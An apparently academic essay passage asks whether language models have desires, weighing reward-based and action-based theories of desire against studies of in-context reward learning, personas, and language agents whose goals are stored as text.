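A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers show the model the start of an existing text and adjust its weights to improve its predictions of what follows. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers make highly rated responses more likely, often by reinforcement learning.

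Pre-training and post-training are both slow and both change the weights, so someone who places desire in the outer loop has to say which stage they mean. If Butlin (2022) is right that reinforcement learning produces goals and supervised learning does not, it would be post-training, and a model that had only gone through pre-training would have no goals, even if it could write well about them.

In the usual kind of post-training, the model never receives its ratings as input. It writes an answer, a rater scores it 1 or 0, and the training program uses that score to change the weights. Butlin's argument that such a reward cannot affect how a network processed its input therefore applies here as it does to a simple feedforward network.

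Things are different when someone writes scores into the prompt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the model's behaviour at its t-th attempt at a task as

π_θ(· | q, C_t), with C_t = ((τ_1, r_1), …, (τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1}))

where q is the description of the task, τ_i is the record of attempt i and r_i is its reward. The context C_t plays the part that the hidden state plays in a recurrent network. It grows with each attempt while θ stays the same, and it disappears when a new session begins. The rewards appear in it as ordinary text, such as the word "Reward" followed by 0.75.

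### When post-training has the structure of meta-reinforcement learning

When post-training rates single answers separately, the model does not receive its rewards as input, which a meta-trained network needs. Post-training has the structure of meta-reinforcement learning if the model makes several attempts at a task within one context and sees the result of each attempt before making the next, and if training adjusts its weights according to the reward from all the attempts. The tasks must also vary enough that the model cannot store the answers in its weights.

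Suppose a model has to fix a bug that has cause A in 60% of tasks and cause B in the other 40%, and the task description doesn't reveal which. The model gets two attempts and earns a reward of 1 for each one that fixes the bug. If it can't see the result of its first attempt, its best policy is to fix A both times, for an expected total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If it can see the result, it can fix A first, then repeat that fix if the tests pass and switch to B if they fail, which raises the expected total to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Training on the total reward with the first result visible would push the weights towards using that result, whereas training on separate answers with no visible results would push them towards always fixing A.

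Visible feedback can also be text. An error message gives the model more information than a score of 0 does, but makes it harder to show that the model is responding to reward. The objection that the bandit network only infers which task it is in would apply more strongly here, because a failed test is plainly evidence about the bug.

Some methods train a model specifically to adapt in context. Kwon and colleagues put algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in this group, though neither trains the network on reward. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a code editor, come closer to the example. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. If developers rewarded such an agent for the outcome of each whole run, over many different programs, they would be doing meta-reinforcement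 learning in the sense set out here.

We can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it had this training. Pre-training texts presumably include many records of programmers reading an error message and then correcting their code, and a model that learned to predict such records might do the same. Its fast loop would then have the same kind of origin as the distilled transformer's.

### Evidence that models learn from rewards in context

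Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, gave language models classification tasks in which the prompt did not show the correct labels, as ordinary examples do, and the models had to find them by trial, guided only by a reward for each answer. Models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters learned this way, even when the labels were abstract and their meaning gave no hint. Learning was unstable until the researchers corrected the problem, and they also report fundamental limits in how the models reason about their errors. Those limits matter for theories of reward because prediction errors can be negative as well as positive, and a learner that used only its successes would ignore the information in its failures.

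Stronger evidence comes from inside a model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, showed that Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, could solve simple reinforcement learning problems described in its prompt. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found features that closely matched the reward prediction error δ. Altering these features changed how the model computed prediction errors and action values, so the features contributed to those computations.

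Demircan and colleagues stress that this signal, which a reward theorist would hope to find in a frozen network, emerged in a model trained only to predict the next token. If they are right, a network can acquire an internal prediction error without reward ever changing its weights, and the inner loop alone might meet the reward theory's condition. The tasks were simple, though, and a critic of algorithm distillation could repeat the earlier objection that a model predicting what a learner would do next may compute the learner's prediction error to make that prediction.

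Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, ask how a transformer could use scores at all. They consider a context that contains several earlier outputs for the same input, each with a score, and they prove that some setting of the weights would make the model's internal state h move by

(η/N) Σ_i r_i y_i

where N is the number of outputs, y_i is a numerical representation of output i, r_i is its score and η sets the size of the step. The state moves furthest towards the outputs with the highest scores. With the softmax function that real transformers use, the influence of each output is proportional to exp(r_i/τ), where τ is a constant (not a record of an attempt, as above). If τ is 1 and two outputs score 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

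The formula resembles REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy's weights to make actions with above-average rewards more likely. The match is exact only in a simplified model, and only if the average score is subtracted from each score. Scores of 1 and 0 then become 0.5 and −0.5, so the state moves towards the better output and away from the worse one. Kaneko and Baldwin present this as proof that a transformer *can* work this way, and test experimentally whether trained ones do something similar.

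They sampled eight outputs for each prompt, showed them to the model with their scores, and measured how much more probable each output became. On a reading comprehension test and a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between an output's score and its gain in probability ranged from 0.49 for a small model, Qwen3-4B, to 0.74 for Llama 3 70B. Attention, the calculation a transformer uses to weight earlier text, also tended to give more weight to outputs with higher scores. They also report that showing a model scored samples shifts its outputs in a similar direction to training its weights on the same samples with REINFORCE. If this holds generally, the inner and outer loops of a language model can change its outputs in similar ways in response to the same rewards.

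The order of the outputs in the prompts could also explain the correlation. They were listed in ascending order of score, so the best one always came last, and models may favour whatever they read most recently. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlation fell close to zero, and they conclude that the numbers drive the effect. This follows if they still measured the correlation with the outputs' true scores. If they used the shuffled scores that the models saw, a value near zero would suggest that the models ignored the scores.

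Two further papers show that models improve when their contexts contain rewards, but this is weaker evidence that the rewards cause the improvement. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), by Kefan Song and colleagues, gives a model its own earlier attempts together with their rewards. According to Kwon and colleagues, the paper reports that language models can function as reinforcement learners with this information alone. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Jiang, Zuo and colleagues credit *Reward Is Enough* with results on tasks including scientific experiments, creative writing and olympiad mathematics.

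Jiang and colleagues wanted a method that works without known correct answers. For each question, their program finds similar questions and has the model answer each one eight times. The most common answer counts as correct. The model then receives a message marking its own answer correct or incorrect, writes feedback on its reasoning, and answers the original question with all of this in its context. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on problems from a hard mathematics competition, and from 34.8% to 55.3% on an easier one.

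The reward in this method measures agreement with the model's most frequent answer, so it gives no outside information about which answer is right. Jiang and colleagues also added related questions, written feedback and a final vote, any of which might account for the gains. The related questions mattered, because random or dissimilar ones gave worse results. Performance also fell in later rounds of some tests as the context filled up, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to distraction by the accumulated history.

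### Flipping, randomising and removing the reward

Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of the reward directly by keeping a model's earlier attempts in its context and changing only the rewards attached to them. Their abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the paper presents results on three. Two, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are sets of programming problems, and the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text-based simulation of school science in which an agent takes many actions, such as moving to the kitchen or examining a metal fork.

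In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B began with an empty context and attempted each task repeatedly, 50 times for programming and 10 times for ScienceWorld. Each new prompt contained up to ten earlier attempts. In some runs, the prompt also showed the true reward for each attempt. In others, it showed flipped rewards, random rewards, or no rewards. When rewards were flipped, a program that passed 75% of its tests appeared with a score of 0.25. For comparison, the model also attempted the tasks with nothing in its context.

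The model did clearly better with true rewards than with an empty context on all three benchmarks, but it improved about as much with random rewards or no rewards. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming problems, but its score was still much closer to its score with true rewards than to its score with an empty context. A system that learned from reward in the ordinary way should have done no better with flipped rewards than with an empty context.

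These curves all come from one model of modest size. Kwon and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 30 problems from each programming benchmark. They gave each model a fixed set of five attempts at each problem, again varying only the rewards. Of the 360 pairs of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over an empty context. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. True rewards gave the best result in only 14 pairs.

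The figure of 14 is hard to interpret. If no two scores were equal, chance alone should have put true rewards first of the three in at least a third of the 147 pairs that showed some improvement, or about 49. The real number was much lower, probably because scores often tied, and this classification counts ties against the reward. More than half of all pairs had no improvement for a reward to influence. The experiment shows that a large effect of reward was rare in these models, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

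Kwon and colleagues then measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced an attempt from its context. For each programming problem, they put ten attempts in the context and had the model write 500 new answers. The table shows the percentage of new answers that matched the worst attempt and the percentage that matched the best.

| What the context contained | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
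| The problem alone | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| True rewards, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2 | 13.2 |

Every effect of the rewards was in the direction reinforcement learning would predict. A true low score made the worst attempt less common, a true high score made the best one more common, and flipping the scores reversed both changes. Kwon and colleagues therefore accept that the model responds to the reward, but they emphasise that the effect is small. Seeing the worst attempt in the context raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.416 on average, and adding a reward changed this by at most 0.058, or about 14%.

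They compare some reward with none. Comparing a true reward with a flipped one comes closer to testing whether the model can tell success from failure, and gives a difference of 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, about 27% of the effect of seeing the attempt. The best attempt also appeared nearly twice as often with its true score as with a flipped one. So the reward had more influence than the 14% suggests, but the order of the attempts still mattered far more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list more than quadrupled its frequency. This supports the worry that the order of the examples explains part of Kaneko and Baldwin's correlation.

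The model also kept copying failures. When it saw no attempts, 16.3% of its answers matched one of the ten by chance. When it saw the attempts with their true rewards, 30.5% did. The rate was still about 27% when every attempt had a reward of 0, and about 30% when the model was explicitly told to try something different. It fell to about 12% when the researchers replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong.

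In a last experiment, Kwon and colleagues took the attempts that had accumulated in a full run and, for some contexts, damaged them by reordering the middle of each attempt or splicing in pieces from other tasks. The table gives the average reward, which can be negative on ScienceWorld.

| Attempts in the context | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Made with an empty context | 0.250 | −32.5 |
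| Accumulated in a full run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced with other tasks | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Made for a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Damaged attempts were about as useful as intact ones. On MBPP+, inserting a random token that broke the program made little difference (0.242). Attempts the model had accumulated while learning were no better than attempts it had made without any context, which is surprising if rewards had been steering it towards better behaviour. Attempts at another programming problem were much worse, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that a context helps when it contains real attempts at the task at hand. The ScienceWorld results support this less clearly, since attempts at a different task scored about the same there as the model's own accumulated ones.

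They conclude that learning from raw attempts and rewards in a prompt is a special case of learning from examples. Earlier research found that examples in a prompt often still help when their labels are random, and rewards seem to behave like those labels.

### What this does to an inner-loop account

On the reward theory, these models' inner loop would carry a desire for some outcome only if representing that outcome drove reward learning. Kwon and colleagues found that the models did represent reward and that this had an effect, but that most of the improvement came from something else. By the reward theory's measure of strength, the models might then have a very weak desire for a high score, but a more natural conclusion is that their improvement within a prompt gives little reason to ascribe a desire for reward to them.

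A defender of the inner loop could object that the models were right to ignore the scores. A competent programmer who sees a correct program with a score of 0 may trust their own reading of the code. This objection would fit De Font-Reaulx's view that reward signals are evidence one can discount, and Kwon and colleagues say their results do not show whether the model fails to take in the reward or overrides it. But a model that judged the programs for itself should have learned less from broken ones and stopped reproducing failed programs when told to try something else.

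The effect of rewards may also depend on the task. In a bandit problem, rewards are the only evidence of which lever is better, whereas in programming the model already knows a lot about what a good answer looks like and has less to learn from rewards. This may explain why Demircan and colleagues found prediction errors in a model solving simple reinforcement learning problems, while Kwon and colleagues found little effect of reward on code. Kwon and colleagues suspect that learning from rewards in a prompt has succeeded mainly where a capable model could already produce good answers. They leave open what happens when rewards favour behaviour the model would not otherwise choose.

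The results are also awkward for the action-based theory. A model that reproduces programs from its prompt whatever their scores is disposed to act, but its disposition does not depend on success. In this respect it resembles Radioman, who turns on radios without seeming to want them on. The model may still be disposed to solve the problem it has been set, and on the action-based theory that might be enough for a desire, but the desire would have little to do with the rewards in the prompt.

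Kwon and colleagues say that models trained to learn from reward in context may behave differently. They did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, and Kaneko and Baldwin's correlations were higher in larger models. Using the results would have helped a model that had practised on many tasks where they were visible, as in the example of the program with a bug. The performance of Wang and colleagues' bandit network fell to chance without its reward input, but removing the rewards from Qwen-3.5-9B's prompt changed almost nothing.

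However, the agent that followed a misleading partner through the coloured spheres had received its own past reward as an input throughout training, and it still ignored repeated penalties. So neither training with visible feedback nor improvement over several attempts shows that a model's fast loop learns from reward. Flipping the scores, as Kwon and colleagues did, would be a better test. If the performance of an agent trained on visible feedback collapsed when its scores were flipped, an inner-loop account of its desires would have much of the support that it lacks for the six models.

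None of this is evidence against an outer-loop account. Post-training might give a model goals that persist in its weights even if the model pays almost no attention to a score in its prompt. It also isn't evidence against a model desiring something other than a score, such as being helpful, if that kind of outcome influenced its learning more than a number did.

### Personas, sessions and post-training

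At the end of his slides on valenced experience, Butlin discusses evaluative representations in language models, meaning internal states that seem to mark things as good or bad. He lists effects on which tasks a model chooses and how it detects errors, then remarks that this "appears to be more an effect of persona modelling than RL post-training". A persona is a character that a model can write as. Pre-training texts come from many people with different likes and dislikes, and representing what each writer would favour helps a model predict what they write.

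The remark is brief and hedged, and it concerns feelings of good and bad, which Butlin distinguishes from motivation. If it also held for desire, it would count against locating a language model's desires in the loop that learns from reward, because post-training might only select one character from the many that pre-training had made available. The evaluations would then come from prediction, and on Butlin's 2022 position it would be hard to count them as the model's goals.

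Evidence about what models prefer does not yet separate these possibilities. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which a range of recent models chose between pairs of outcomes. All of them had coherent preferences, such as for saving more lives and for human lives over animal ones, and the preferences were mostly similar across models. Similar pre-training texts could explain that, but so could similar post-training. The post treats these preferences only as candidate desires, and whether they can motivate a model still needs testing. The reward theory also needs to distinguish preference from reward, because a model could choose one outcome over another without that outcome having any effect as a reward.

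The idea of a persona also raises the question of what would have the desires. An abstract on Butlin's PhilPeople page, for a co-written paper, lists three leading candidates for the entity associated with a language model that should count as a mind, if any should: the virtual instance, the instance-persona and the model-persona. Judging by the names, these are roughly one running copy of the model, a character as it appears in one such copy, and a character that belongs to the model more generally. If the mind is either of the first two, a desire need not outlast a session, and the context is a natural place to look for what distinguishes one mind from another. The weights are a more natural place to look if the mind is the model-persona.

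Goldstein and Levinstein make a related choice explicit. Small changes in a prompt can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, and they regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies:

- Each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. An instance that is playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, even if another session with the same model is devoted to writing poems.
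- The model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varied behaviour serves that goal.

They do not discuss the reward theory here or ask which loop matters. If the agents are separate, the differences relevant to that question are in the context, because the weights are the same in every session. A stable goal of pleasing the user would most plausibly be stored in the weights, and post-training on people's ratings is an obvious candidate for its source.

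Goldstein and Levinstein also respond to an argument, based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, that a system has a belief only if it can revise that belief in response to strong evidence. A language model with frozen weights may seem unable to do this. They answer that it learns from its context, and that people also forget some of what they come to believe, so forgetting everything at the end of a session is no special reason to deny that a model has beliefs. They suggest that the weights hold lasting, dispositional representations and the activations hold occurrent ones, and they allow that a model might have only occurrent beliefs.

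Standing and occurrent desires might divide in the same way, though they make the point only about beliefs. That would fit the mixed answer for the bandit network. The argument would carry over only in part, because a desire need not be revised in light of evidence as a belief should. A model that keeps the same goals throughout a session, whatever rewards it sees, may therefore be less deficient as a desirer than a model that could not revise its beliefs would be as a believer.

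Goldstein and Levinstein find the case for desires stronger in coding agents, since these agents break a goal into parts, make plans and revise them. But they also note that a user's prompt sets the agent's goals, that nothing carries over from one session to the next, and that an agent's tendencies may be a patchwork left by pre-training, fine-tuning and instructions. They leave open whether coding agents have desires.

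### Goals stored as text

Language agents can also keep information outside the weights and activations. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent has a memory stream, a file of English sentences that records what it has observed and what it is supposed to want. The program selects important entries, passes them to a language model and prompts it for a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the best candidate for such an agent's desire that P is a sentence in this file stating that the agent desires P.

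One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting the other residents and asking what activities they would like. Deleting that goal from the description would presumably have ended the project without changing any weights. On the action-based theory, and on most of the others that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey, the agent's desire thus depends on text that neither loop produced.

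In the abstract of *The agency in language agents*, Butlin questions whether language agents are agents, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, his answer is that many of them are.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not consider the reward theory when they discuss desire. On that theory, the party planner's sentence is probably not a desire. It persists and leads to action, but nothing in the design makes representing a successful party strengthen whatever led to that representation. The sentence is closer to an instruction that the agent keeps.

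Another of their examples, Voyager, suits the theory better. It is an agent that plays Minecraft with the help of the language model GPT-4. When Voyager successfully makes a new item, the program adds the instructions for making it to a library of skills, which Voyager can use in later projects. Its successes therefore cause lasting learning, although GPT-4's weights stay fixed and the library is not part of the model's activity. Kwon and colleagues exclude skill libraries from their conclusions, so their finding that rewards hardly matter need not apply to Voyager.

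This is perhaps the closest a language agent comes to Juan's learning on the dance floor. But the library only stores ways of doing things. The developers gave Voyager its overall goal, to become the best Minecraft player in the world, as a sentence in GPT-4's prompt. If they replaced that sentence, the same process would presumably start collecting skills for the new goal.
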